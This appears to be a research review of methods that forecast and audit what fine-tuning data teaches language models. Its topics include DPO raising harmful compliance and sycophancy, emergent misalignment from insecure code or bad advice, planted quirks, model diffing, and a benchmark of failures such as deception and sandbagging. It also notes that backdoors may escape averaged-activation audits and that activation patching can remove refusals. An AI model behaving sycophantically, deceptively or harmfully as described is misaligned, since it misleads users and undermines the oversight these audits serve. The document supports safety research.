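*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how easily researchers can interpret a planted trait depends strongly on the training method. In one of its experiments, about 1.2% of the preference data for a small OLMo 2 model promotes Italian food, and several rewriting prompts keep the altered responses from sharing a recognisable style. Goodfire's planted responses all come from one model and one template. If they share a style that the rest of Dolci lacks, a method could find that style without detecting the trait.

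### Repairs

The simplest repair is to delete the pairs that teach the unwanted behaviour. A second option, reward shaping, keeps every pair but changes how strongly each one affects the training. It adds a term to the DPO loss from the background section:

−log σ( β [ r(chosen) − r(rejected) ] + λ [ s(chosen) − s(rejected) ] ),

where s is a response's projection on a trait direction and λ sets the strength. At the start of training, both r terms are zero and an ordinary pair has a weight of 0.5. If the chosen response shows more of an unwanted trait and the added term is +2, the weight falls to σ(−2), or about 0.12. The model has less reason to learn the trait, because the added term already accounts for the preference. To protect refusals, the researchers made λ negative. Pairs that reward complying then count for less, and pairs that reward refusing count for more.

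The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers on several safety tests. The first three models were trained on Dolci and the last on Tulu 3, a similar dataset. The repairs used a refusal direction, not the feature clusters.

| Harmful answers (%) | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | 5% of pairs deleted | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
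| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

Both repairs worked, and the models kept nearly all of DPO's gains on general benchmarks. Goodfire calls this an improvement in both safety and performance, but reward shaping also made the models refuse more safe requests. OLMo 3 7B complied with 98.0% of safe requests after ordinary DPO, 93.2% after deleting pairs, and 80.4% after reward shaping. For the smaller models, the researchers tried several settings and reported the best, which probably makes the repairs look slightly better than they are.

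Refusal was also the exception in Rosser and Lee's filtering experiments, where deleting examples did little to reduce other habits. The narrower behaviours in Dolci fit that pattern:

| | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best repair | Share of the rise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken links | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
| Praise in physics answers | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |
| Fan-fiction score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |
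| Benchmarks identified | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |

Only the reduction in links was statistically reliable. It came from deleting 9,732 pairs whose chosen responses contained links, but most of the rise in links remained. Deleting the fan-fiction cluster raised that score slightly, to 3.91, and deleting the benchmark cluster raised identification to 28%.

These results cast doubt on Goodfire's claim that the method identifies the specific examples responsible for a behaviour. If a cluster caused a behaviour by itself, deleting it should have removed most of the rise. For the fan fiction, the researchers found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the earlier instruction data. They suggest that the model had already learned the genre there, and that other preference pairs led the model to produce it. In that case the forecast was right about the behaviour but wrong about which data caused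 it, so a team could use it to decide what to test after training but not what to delete.

When the researchers tried to stop the model from learning one formatting habit, such as bold type, its use of tables, emojis and dashes usually fell as well. Many of the directions evidently represented heavy formatting in general. Repairs based on single autoencoder features were more specific but removed less of the targeted habit.

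### Sycophancy spread across the dataset

Goodfire expected DPO on Dolci to make the model more sycophantic in general, but found almost no change on 15 tests. The researchers also found little data with clearly sycophantic responses outside the physics cluster. Blank, Ying and colleagues got a very different result with the same dataset. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it could answer, then objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

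The choice of model probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because training a version of Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci also more than doubled the rate. The choice of test is a more likely explanation. Only one of Goodfire's 15 tests closely resembles this one, and the average could hide a rise on that test.

The cause seems to be which models wrote the responses. Qwen3-32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank, Ying and colleagues trained only on pairs from these two models, the student's rate reached 35%. When they swapped the chosen and rejected responses, it fell to 0.6%. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates predicted the student's rate with an R² of 0.76. This R² is lower than Goodfire's 0.9, but the method forecasts measured behaviour in separately trained models and requires no activations.

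Reading the pairs would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 conversations in Dolci include a factual correction by the user, and none of them shows the model giving in. A language-model judge found that chosen responses agreed with users very slightly less often than rejected ones. Deleting the 60,000 pairs ranked highest by Xiao and Aranguri's method did not reduce the behaviour. Training on a random 75,000 of the two-model pairs produced all of it.

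Goodfire's statistic is poorly suited to an effect like this. It subtracts the average outside a data cluster from the average inside, so a shift that is equally strong everywhere gives zero in every cluster. Also reporting the overall average difference between chosen and rejected responses would reveal such a shift, but only if some feature captures it. A feature for agreeing with the user would, if anything, have predicted a slight fall.

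## Forecasting changes in values and alignment scores

A forecast is easier to check against a fixed list of traits than against feature clusters that someone has to interpret. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a July 2026 study from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, uses a list of 265 values, such as "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity". The researchers tried to forecast which values fine-tuning would strengthen or weaken relative to the others, using only the dataset and the model before training.

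### Ranking 265 values

They measured values with 43,960 test queries that Jifan Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. Each query sets two values against each other without naming them. For instance, a request for a joke about a friend's divorce could set playfulness against sensitivity. Every query comes with 14 sample responses by Claude 4 Opus, which range from strongly opposing each value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). A language-model judge scores the tested model's response on both values by comparing it with these samples, and the value with the higher score counts as the one the response favours.

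A Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into ratings, then gives each value a score s. It sets the probability that value i beats value j to

σ(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. A value whose score is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. The researchers took the idea of describing a model by such a ranking from Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, who hoped that a complete enough account of a model's values would predict its behaviour in untested situations.

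Only differences between scores matter, since adding 5 to all of them would leave every probability unchanged. The test can therefore show that a model has come to favour luxury over caution, but not that both values have become stronger.

The values of Olmo 3 7B, the main model studied, changed most during instruction SFT and DPO. SFT strengthened values related to safety, such as "trauma responsiveness". DPO then weakened those and strengthened values like "luxury" and "goal orientation", which fits the loss of caution that Goodfire found after DPO on Dolci. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, changed little, and the researchers suspect this is because it rewarded only answers that a program could verify.

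### From a dataset to a ranking

For each training example i, the researchers compute a vector dᵢ for the direction in which the example should push the model. In the version that uses activations, this is the difference between the dataset's response and the model's own for SFT, and between the chosen and rejected responses for DPO. They also build a vector vₖ for each value k from the test's sample responses. The forecast for value k is

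vₖ · (1/n) Σ dᵢ,

the projection of the dataset's mean difference on that value's vector. They rank the 265 forecasts and compare this ranking with the actual changes using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The researchers do not treat a positive projection as a forecast that a value will rise, because the value vectors may share a large component that many datasets would align with. Suppose the vector for playfulness is (0.5, 1), the vector for caution is (−0.5, 1), and a dataset's mean difference is (0.2, 1). The projections are 1.1 for playfulness and 0.9 for caution. Both are positive, although the dataset points away from caution in the first component, the only one where the two vectors differ. Comparing the projections still correctly ranks playfulness above caution, because the shared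 component adds 1 to each.

Changes in trained models show a similar pattern. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base separately on 24 traits and measured how each fine-tuning shifted the activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, even though some traits looked like opposites in the models' behaviour. A direction common to all the fine-tuned models accounted for about half the length of each shift.

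Another approach is to compare many datasets along one value's vector, as Chen and colleagues did with persona vectors. This requires training the same model on several known datasets before making a forecast for a new one. Comparing different values within one dataset avoids that extra training, but it assumes that equal projections on different value vectors mean equal changes in the values. If one value's vector has a larger shared component than the others, that value will rank too high for every dataset that aligns with the shared component.

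### Activations, gradients and text embeddings

The researchers tried two other versions of dᵢ. One is the negative gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The other replaces the activations with vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. This second version uses no part of the model being trained.

Most forecasts correlated positively with the real changes, and activations gave the most consistent results across the trained models. Text embeddings did better than activations for SFT but worse for DPO. Text embeddings measure general meaning, which is apparently enough to detect values that a dataset's responses openly express. This helps teams that fine-tune a proprietary model and can't record its activations, but it also means there is little reason to use activations for ordinary SFT data.

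Gradients did not outperform activations, which is a little surprising because they are closer to what training does and can reveal hidden traits in number lists when activations do not. One possible reason is that the value vectors come from activations, and a gradient can point well away from the activation vector it should reveal, as the Fisher matrix showed in the discussion of number lists.

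The best evidence for using activations to forecast these changes comes from code. The model card *Olmo Code Bug 54k* describes training Olmo with DPO on 54,000 pairs, with incorrect code as the chosen response and correct code as the rejected one. Some safety-related values fell, although the data contained only programming. Text embeddings could not predict these changes, but predictions from activations correlated moderately with them.

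The researchers conclude that a good method should use the model's own way of representing the data. This may be right, but the evidence comes from one dataset, and another explanation is that an embedding model may be bad at representing the difference between working and broken code. In that case, activations from any capable language model would work. Forecasting Olmo's changes from Llama's activations would help to test this. If the forecasts were just as good, the benefit wouldn't come from using the activations of the particular model that is about to be trained.

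### One factor behind many values

For many of the 265 values, the sample response that most strongly favours the value is a refusal. For example, a model can show respect for "intellectual property rights" by declining a request. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favourable sample responses that were refusals. Among 12 leading models, this score had a strong positive correlation with the Claude models' value rankings and a strong negative correlation with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A model's ranking of the 265 values may therefore largely reflect how readily it refuses.

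The project's most impressive number comes from an earlier short paper, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, in which Sun, Conmy and Engels reported a Spearman correlation of 0.741 between the forecast and actual changes during Olmo's DPO stage. They also found that most of the change came from the model refusing less, and concluded that their method was probably just detecting this drop in refusals.

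A forecast can achieve a high correlation by getting one thing right, as a simple calculation that is not in the paper shows. Suppose half the values involve refusing and half do not, and training lowers every value in the first half relative to every value in the second. A forecast that gets this right but orders the values at random within each half would have an average correlation of 0.75, or −0.75 if it had the direction of the change wrong. Real values don't divide so neatly, but 0.741 is clearly compatible with a forecast based only on which values go with refusing and the prediction that refusals will fall. The 265 values are therefore far from 265 independent tests, and the number of separately trained models is a better guide to how much evidence there is.

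The projections can often predict whether a dataset will make a model refuse more or less, which is still worth knowing. Refusal scores can't predict this because they are fixed properties of the test. For some models, the forecasts also matched the changes better than the refusal scores did, so they must contain information that the refusal scores don't.

To reduce the confound, the researchers used a second set of queries, written so that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would answer them, and none of the sample responses were refusals. Changes on this test still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly. Values associated with caution apparently change together even when refusing isn't an option. The value vectors have the same structure, with two directions explaining much of their variation. One runs from safe to unsafe values and the other from emotion to logic. Forecasts based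 only on the leading directions were sometimes slightly better than forecasts based on the full vectors.

Choosing narrower targets is one way to get more independent tests. *may research note*, from a project to map the values of language models, describes training a model to obey single prohibitions on particular behaviours, which are easier to check than abstract values. It reports that one can predict, to some extent, how such training generalises.

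### Where the forecasts fail

The method made a wrong forecast for the harmlessness part of Helpful and Harmless (HH), a public set of preference pairs from Anthropic. It predicted that DPO on these pairs would make Olmo safer, because the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, but Olmo became less safe.

According to the researchers, this happened because both responses were much less safe than what Olmo would have written. On an invented safety scale from 0 to 10, the rejected response might score 2, the chosen one 4 and Olmo's own 9. The chosen response would then be 2 points safer than the rejected one but 5 points less safe than Olmo's own. Training Olmo to prefer responses that score 4 over ones that score 2 may lead it to write responses that score 4, even though its own response does not appear in the DPO loss. A team could check for this problem before training by having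 the frozen model answer the same prompts and comparing its answers with the chosen ones. The problem should be smaller when the model being trained wrote both responses.

The result might not have surprised people who knew the dataset. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH, had already pointed out that nobody knew how much this widely used dataset made models more harmless.

The forecasts also failed for two of Olmo's SFT stages. For SFT, the method subtracts the model's own response from the dataset's. This makes less sense for a base model, which has never learned to answer as an assistant, or when training is long enough to overwrite much of what the model had learned. The failure is serious because instruction SFT was one of the two stages that changed Olmo's values most. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), SFT generally sets a model's values and later preference training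 rarely realigns them. If Olmo's large shift during DPO is unusual, the method works best at a stage that normally affects values less than SFT does.

The researchers also ran DPO on a 16,000-pair version of Olmo's preference data, and then again with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Swapping reverses every dᵢ, so the two forecasts are equal and opposite, but the actual changes in values were not. They were small and hard to predict with the original pairs but larger with the swapped pairs, where the values most associated with refusing rose.

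The researchers suggest that Olmo was already fairly safe after SFT, and that reinforcing this was easier than reversing it. At the start of training, the DPO loss gives every pair the same weight, so the first update on the swapped pairs is exactly opposite to the first update on the originals. The asymmetry must therefore come from later steps, or from how the model's answers respond to a given change in its parameters. A forecast from the frozen model's average activations doesn't account for either.

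The forecast also does not predict severity. Llama 8B's activations placed three datasets of harmful advice, on finance, medicine and sport, in nearly the same direction among the values, and the three trained models did end up with similar rankings, but the forecast did not indicate how openly misaligned they would become.

### Samples and halves of a dataset

Forecasts from 1% of a dataset (about 540 pairs for the buggy code) were stable and similar to forecasts from all of it, so the values must have been present throughout the data. Shared format is a less likely explanation here than for MDF's forecasts from four examples, because this method subtracts one response from another to the same prompt. However, the subtraction would not remove a consistent difference in length or style.

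A small sample is much less useful for finding rare problems. A typical cluster, such as the one behind the invented links or the one behind the fan fiction, has 260 pairs, so a 1% sample of Dolci would contain only two or three of them.

The researchers split datasets in half by projection and trained on each half separately to test whether the average matters for training as well as for forecasting. The model card *Olmo WildChat* describes this test for SFT on 10,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with an AI assistant, using values such as "Balanced and measured approaches". *Olmo HH Helpful* describes the test for DPO on 52,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH, using values such as "Gender equity".

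Training on all of WildChat made Olmo safer, and training on only the safer half made it safer still. Training on all the helpfulness pairs made it less safe, and training on only the less safe half reduced safety further. One would normally expect half the data to cause a smaller change, so these results are good evidence that the two halves of each dataset partly cancelled each other out.

Training on the opposing halves produced smaller changes, and the method predicted them less well. The researchers infer that the size of a change also depends on how strong, coherent and well written the examples are, qualities their ranking doesn't measure.

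### Predictions from the test questions

A fine-tuned model can behave well on one question and badly on the next. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct scored 98.8 out of 100 for harmlessness on a question about gender roles and 79.8 on one about making a quick buck. The second score rose to 96.6 in a JSON version of the question and fell to 73.7 in a version with a template. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict such differences from the activations of the model before fine-tuning. (This is Yuchen Zhang, not the Zhang behind the values test.)

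Their method has four steps:

1. Run each test question, without an answer, through the earlier model and record its activation at the last layer.
2. Project the activation on 150 random directions and square each result.
3. Fine-tune the model, sample 50 or 100 answers to each question, and have a language model score them for harmlessness.
4. On some of the questions, fit a Lasso regression that predicts the average score from the 150 squares, then test it on the remaining questions. Lasso is a form of linear regression that sets many of its coefficients to zero, which helps to prevent overfitting.

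Squaring a projection discards its sign, but this loses less information because all activations share an offset b. If the offset contributes 10 along some direction and two questions differ from it by +1 and −1, their squared projections are 121 and 81, so the regression can still distinguish them.

The table gives the results for activations from the instruction-tuned model, averaged over the question's tokens or taken from the last token. R² is the share of the variation between questions that the regression explains. The error is the root-mean-square error, in points on the 100-point scale.

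| Fine-tuning data and test questions | R², average | R², last token | Error, average | Error, last token | Error if predicting the mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, 1,414 general questions | 0.44 | 0.39 | 19.7 | 20.6 | 26.5 |
| Risky financial advice, 320 harmfulness questions | 0.52 | 0.49 | 16.4 | 17.1 | 24.1 |
| Insecure code, 320 harmfulness questions | 0.22 | 0.38 | 20.8 | 18.6 | 24.0 |

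The first row is for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the others are for its coding version. Activations from the pretrained models, before any instruction tuning, did about as well, with R² between 0.27 and 0.48. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the scores among the questions 200 times, no shuffled version matched the real result, so the relationship is not due to chance. But an error of 16 to 21 points is large, and predicting the mean for every question is an easy baseline to beat. The regression may have learned little more than which kinds of question tend to bring out harmful answers. Running it on text embeddings of the same questions would show whether activations predict the scores any better.

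This prediction also differs from the value forecasts because it is made from the questions rather than the training data. The data affect it only through the scores in step 3, which come from an already fine-tuned model. The method can therefore estimate how a fine-tuned model will do on further questions, but it can't be used to warn a team before training. As Zhang and colleagues note, the earlier model can't be the whole explanation, since every narrow dataset would then produce the same pattern of scores.

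The results show how much accuracy a forecast loses when it leaves out the test prompt, as the simplified formula in the theory section does. The last column is roughly the standard deviation of scores across questions, so even a perfect forecast of the average would typically be off by about 25 points on a single question.

The training recipe also affects alignment scores. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the bad financial advice with various learning rates and schedules. Across these runs, training loss had a correlation of 0.84 with alignment scores on the 320 harmfulness questions, so models that had learned the advice better tended to be more misaligned.

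The last two rows of the table share a model and a set of questions, so a regression fitted to the scores after training on financial advice could be tested on the scores after training on insecure code. This simple test would bring the method closer to forecasting. If the regression predicted the second set of scores well, a team could fit it once, on a dataset it had already used, and then apply it to new datasets before training on them. Zhang and colleagues do not report this test.

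## Comparing activations before and after training

An auditor who has both the original and fine-tuned versions of a model can measure how training changed the activations. The auditor runs the same text through both versions, subtracts the old activation from the new one at each position, and averages the differences. The subtraction removes most of the offset b. Researchers call such comparisons model diffing.

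### A trace on unrelated text

The text doesn't need to have anything to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and looked only at the first five tokens of each. At the middle layer, they computed one average per position j:

δⱼ = (1/n) Σ [ h_after(xᵢ, j) − h_before(xᵢ, j) ].

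The first token or two of a text contain almost no information about its subject, so this average can hardly reflect the subject. It mainly reflects what training adds regardless of the input, which is the constant c of the theory section. The trace also appeared at later positions, up to the 128th, but was generally weaker there.

They decoded the averages in three ways. The first was the logit lens. The second was Patchscope, which uses a prompt that repeats items (man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello) and ends in a question mark. They replaced the activation at the question mark with the scaled difference, and the model tended to predict words related to what the difference represented. Third, they steered the fine-tuned model with the difference while it answered neutral requests, using the largest coefficient that kept the text coherent.

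One of their test models was the Qwen2.5-7B student that Cloud and colleagues had trained on number lists from a cat-loving teacher. Its Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, it mentioned a "cozy cat coffee" in response to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model trained on risky financial advice produced "stocks" and "investments". Across the test models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training data, counting only the best of the five positions for each model.

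Training also leaves a trace in the model's output. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares next-token scores, instead of activations, before and after training. The tokens whose scores change most reveal what the model was trained on, even when the scores are compared on unrelated text.

### An agent with and without the differences

To check that they were not reading too much into lists of tokens, Minder and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5 work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. The agent saw the decoded tokens and some steered answers, and could ask both versions of each model a limited number of questions. A second agent could also question the models but saw only ordinary answers. Another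 language model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The differences clearly helped, but the method is better at finding the subject of the training than at finding what went wrong in it. A grade of 2 is easy to earn. For a model with false beliefs about cakes, the agent only had to name cake baking as the topic. With the differences alone, the agent could reliably detect bad training data or odd behaviour for only three of the six models trained on harmful advice.

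This matters for a team that has the dataset, because the team already knows the dataset is about cakes. Of these models, the cat lover is the clearest case where the activations reveal something that reading the data would not. The agent identified the model's preference without asking any questions.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that none of the 33 models had a backdoor. Training a model to show a behaviour only after a trigger is less likely to change its activations on all text, so an average over unrelated text might miss the behaviour.

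### Overfitting and ordinary data

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the new model's activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the old model's. For example, if δ points along the first coordinate, a new activation of (3, 4) and an old one of (1, 5) would give (1, 4).

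Removing the constant raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, so the constant had been useful there. On ordinary text, removing it lowered the loss in a Qwen and a Llama model, so the constant had increased the loss there. In Gemma 3 1B, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, about as much as it did with unrelated directions. Full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA, so the effect does not depend on low-rank training.

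Adding 4,000 ordinary web documents to a training set of 40,000 synthetic ones weakened the trace considerably, and in Llama 3.2 1B the trace fell to the baseline. That model also learned the false facts less well. With equal amounts of both kinds of text, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

Forecasts based on a dataset's mean activation are poorly suited to predicting this sensitivity. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 moves the mean only 9% of the way towards that of ordinary text, so a forecast that depends linearly on the mean would barely change, while the trace left by training shrinks a great deal. A likely reason is that training on ordinary text penalises a model for representing baking in every context, so the model has to learn when baking is relevant. Averaging doesn't capture this kind of competition between examples.

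A model can be harmful even when the trace is weak. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the harmful advice used for training, the trace shrank, but the models remained misaligned. The subject of the advice (finance, medicine or sports) affected their misalignment much more than the mixing did.

Comparing activations revealed little about broad training. The differences between three pretrained models and their official chat versions were no more informative than the baselines, apart from seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the circumstance", that the grader had counted as relevant. A company's general instruction data is probably more like chat training data than like 40,000 documents about one subject.

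### Same behaviour, different readability

Researchers call purpose-built test models "model organisms". In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues asked how much the success of such methods depends on how the test model was built. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters each, based on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, to have one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

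They used seven training methods. Six began after the model's normal training and used SFT on example answers, SFT on synthetic documents, or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, which they consider more realistic, put the quirk into less than 2.5% of the pairs in a normal DPO stage. They adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

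The table gives their results for OLMo models with the submarine quirk. The last two columns show how much probability the logit lens assigned to relevant tokens when applied to the activation differences.

| Training method | Answers mentioning submarines | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk within the normal DPO stage | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Later DPO, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
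| Later DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Later SFT on answers, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Later SFT on answers, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

At the last layer, the most readable model scores 20 times as high as the least readable one, although the least readable model's behavior is slightly stronger. One layer earlier, the model that was easiest to read is the hardest. An auditor who had tested the logit lens on only one of these models, at one layer, could have reached very different conclusions about the method depending on which model and layer they chose. The subtraction was also essential, because the logit lens gave relevant tokens about 0.001% of the probability or less at these two layers when applied to the new model's activations alone.

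Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, gave similar results. An investigator that read the oracles' descriptions of the differences identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% when the quirk had been part of the normal DPO stage. Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models on the quirky models' answers, using a different base model to avoid subliminal learning. These students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but the investigator's accuracy fell to 16.3%. One possible explanation is that the original training data had an unnatural style that made the teachers' quirks easy to identify, and the students were not trained on text in that style.

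The source of the data also mattered. When the researchers replaced the submarine data with newly generated examples, the new models showed the quirk just as often but were generally harder to read. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training doesn't explain these gaps.

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons with oracles, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and left it about the same in four. Minder and colleagues had found a reliable drop, but they kept the amount of quirk data fixed, and some of their diluted models learned the false facts less well. Part of that drop may therefore be due to weaker learning. Szablewski and colleagues compensated for dilution by training on more examples. For the cake quirk in OLMo, for example, DPO processed 13,504 examples with mixing and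 2,688 without.

The models here are small and their quirks are harmless, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. But the results are a good reason to distrust any claim based only on test models built one way, including claims based on MDF's biased datasets or Goodfire's planted traits.

The matched models could also provide a strict test for forecasts of how strongly a model will learn a behaviour. Several datasets teach OLMo the same quirk to nearly the same strength under known training recipes. If a method's forecasts for these datasets differed as widely as the readability scores do, the method would be measuring something other than future behaviour.

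### Giving a model its old activations

Finding a difference between two models' activations does not show that the new model's behaviour depends on it. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested for this dependence by running an old and a new model on the same text and replacing the new model's activations at one layer with the old model's, at every token. This is equivalent to running the old model up to that layer and the new model from there on.

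Giving a fine-tuned model activations from the original model mostly restored its old behaviour, even with many fine-tuned layers still running. In a version of Qwen2.5-14B that bad medical advice had made broadly misaligned, using the original model's activations at layer 20 of 48 cut the rate of misaligned answers from 35.6% to 5.0%. Its medical advice scored 58 out of 100, compared with 82 for the original model, so some of the effect on medical advice remained after most of the broad misalignment had gone. The same operation can also undo desirable training. Llama 2's chat model stopped refusing many harmful requests when it received activations from the version without chat training.

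| What the chat model receives at layer 10 | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Its own activations | 97% |
| The old model's activations on the same text | 28% |
| Its own, plus noise as large as the difference | 98% |
| Its own, plus the average difference | 94% |

In the second row, slightly more than half of the non-refusals were incoherent, and the rest complied. In the last row, which is the most relevant to forecasting, adding one fixed vector, the average difference between the old and new activations, left refusal almost intact. Reversing refusal required the old activation for each token of that particular text. So the average difference can show what training was about without containing everything that training changed, and the constant-vector account is incomplete for refusal. Minder and colleagues amplified their average differences as much as they could while keeping the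 output coherent, which may be why the effects were so visible.

The layer at which behaviour reverts depends on the training recipe. Sharma and Trivedi taught the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, using the same data. All the models refused at least 99% of harmful prompts. After LoRA, refusal fell halfway back to the old rate when they replaced the activations at a layer between 12 and 20 of the model's 32 layers. After full fine-tuning, this happened only at layer 30 or 31, or not at all.

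A reversal also doesn't show where the model stores a behaviour. Early layers from the original model were enough to remove emergent misalignment, but to create it in the original model, Sharma and Trivedi had to supply activations that had passed through most of the fine-tuned layers.

### From traces to forecasts

Model diffing supports the constant-vector account for narrow training, but much less for broad training. It provides little evidence about whether a dataset mean can replace that vector, because computing δ requires the trained model.

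The little evidence available does not favour the dataset mean. As a baseline for Patchscope, Minder and colleagues decoded average activations without subtracting one model's from the other's. They describe taking these averages over the fine-tuning data, which would make the old model's average a kind of dataset mean. Decoding the old model's average gave far fewer relevant tokens than decoding the difference. But this isn't a fair test of MDF, because the average was uncentred and covered only the first five tokens of each example, when the model had processed almost none of the text.

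The gap is clearer with number lists. Hadley and Gultepe found no trace of the teacher's favorite animal in a frozen model's activations on these lists. In another study, a model that had learned to love cats from such lists had activations that pointed to cats even on unrelated web text. The two studies used different models, but the contrast is expected if training creates the readable trace.

A direct test would be simple for models whose training data are available. Researchers could compute the old model's mean activation on each fine-tuning dataset, subtract its mean on ordinary text, and compare the result with δ from the trained model. They could then inject each vector separately into the old model and see whether both change its answers in the same way. If the changes matched across different training methods and data mixtures, the dataset mean would be a reasonable basis for a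 forecast.

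## Forecasts that do not read activations

A team can also have a language model read the dataset and predict what training on it will do. This method can be used on proprietary models, whose activations outsiders can't record. In the results described so far, text embeddings forecast value changes from SFT data better than activations did, but the keyword search and the GPT-4o judge in the MDF experiments found nothing, and Wang and colleagues say that human annotators can't effectively identify the signals either. Larger tests suggest that reading the data works better than these failures imply, although readers do miss a lot.

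### A benchmark of 5,000 forecasts

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on a selection of 32 datasets and measured 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy, deception and sandbagging. They ask more than 5,000 questions, each about how likely it is that training a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure mode emerge.

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one flaw in one field, such as financial forecasts that hide their uncertainty. GPT-4o wrote the responses, and the researchers kept those that GPT-5 classified as flawed but predicted a safety reviewer would not flag. Six datasets contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from Dolci's instruction data and UltraChat, a public set of conversations. In most of these 16, 10% to 50% of the examples are flawed.

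To measure a failure mode, the researchers asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, before and after training. In one question, a user wants approval for putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option praises the user's instinct. The benchmark's threshold for drift, which a significant rise must exceed to count as the failure emerging, is

μ + Kσ,

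where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the harmless datasets caused in the same model. The researchers set K for each model so that at most 5% of held-out harmless results would pass. If harmless training raised a rate by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K were 3, a rise would have to exceed 1.7 points.

The test set pairs the five most capable models with nine datasets kept out of the forecasters' training. It has 426 cases, and the failure emerged in 95 of them. The AUROC in the table measures how well each forecaster ranks those 95 cases above the rest, where 0.5 is chance.

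| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, predicting its own changes | 0.448 |
| Frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| Frontier models shown how weaker models changed on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression on the same four signals | 0.801 |

Frontier models were poor at predicting what a model would learn when they had only the training data and a description of the task. The target models were even worse at predicting their own changes, but they are weaker models, so this may not reflect a special lack of self-knowledge. Their poor predictions are also weak evidence about what their activations contain, since a model may be unable to put into words something a researcher could measure inside it.

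AUROC depends only on the ranking of the cases. The Brier score also depends on the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Logistic regression scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol with the same signals ranked the cases well but scored 0.206, which is worse than the score of about 0.173 from always forecasting 22%, the overall rate in the test set.

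### What the four signals contribute

The best forecaster combines these signals, all available before the target model is trained on the dataset:

- **Base rate:** how often this failure emerged in earlier training runs with other models and datasets.
- **Coherence:** how consistently and deliberately the data push towards this failure. A GPT-5 agent searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 rows and writes a short report. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gives a score from 0 to 100, based on the report and some of the rows.
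- **Breadth:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode. Datasets that cause one failure usually cause several, and this score had a correlation of 0.79 with the number that emerged.
- **Prior tendency:** how often the target model already chooses the misaligned option.

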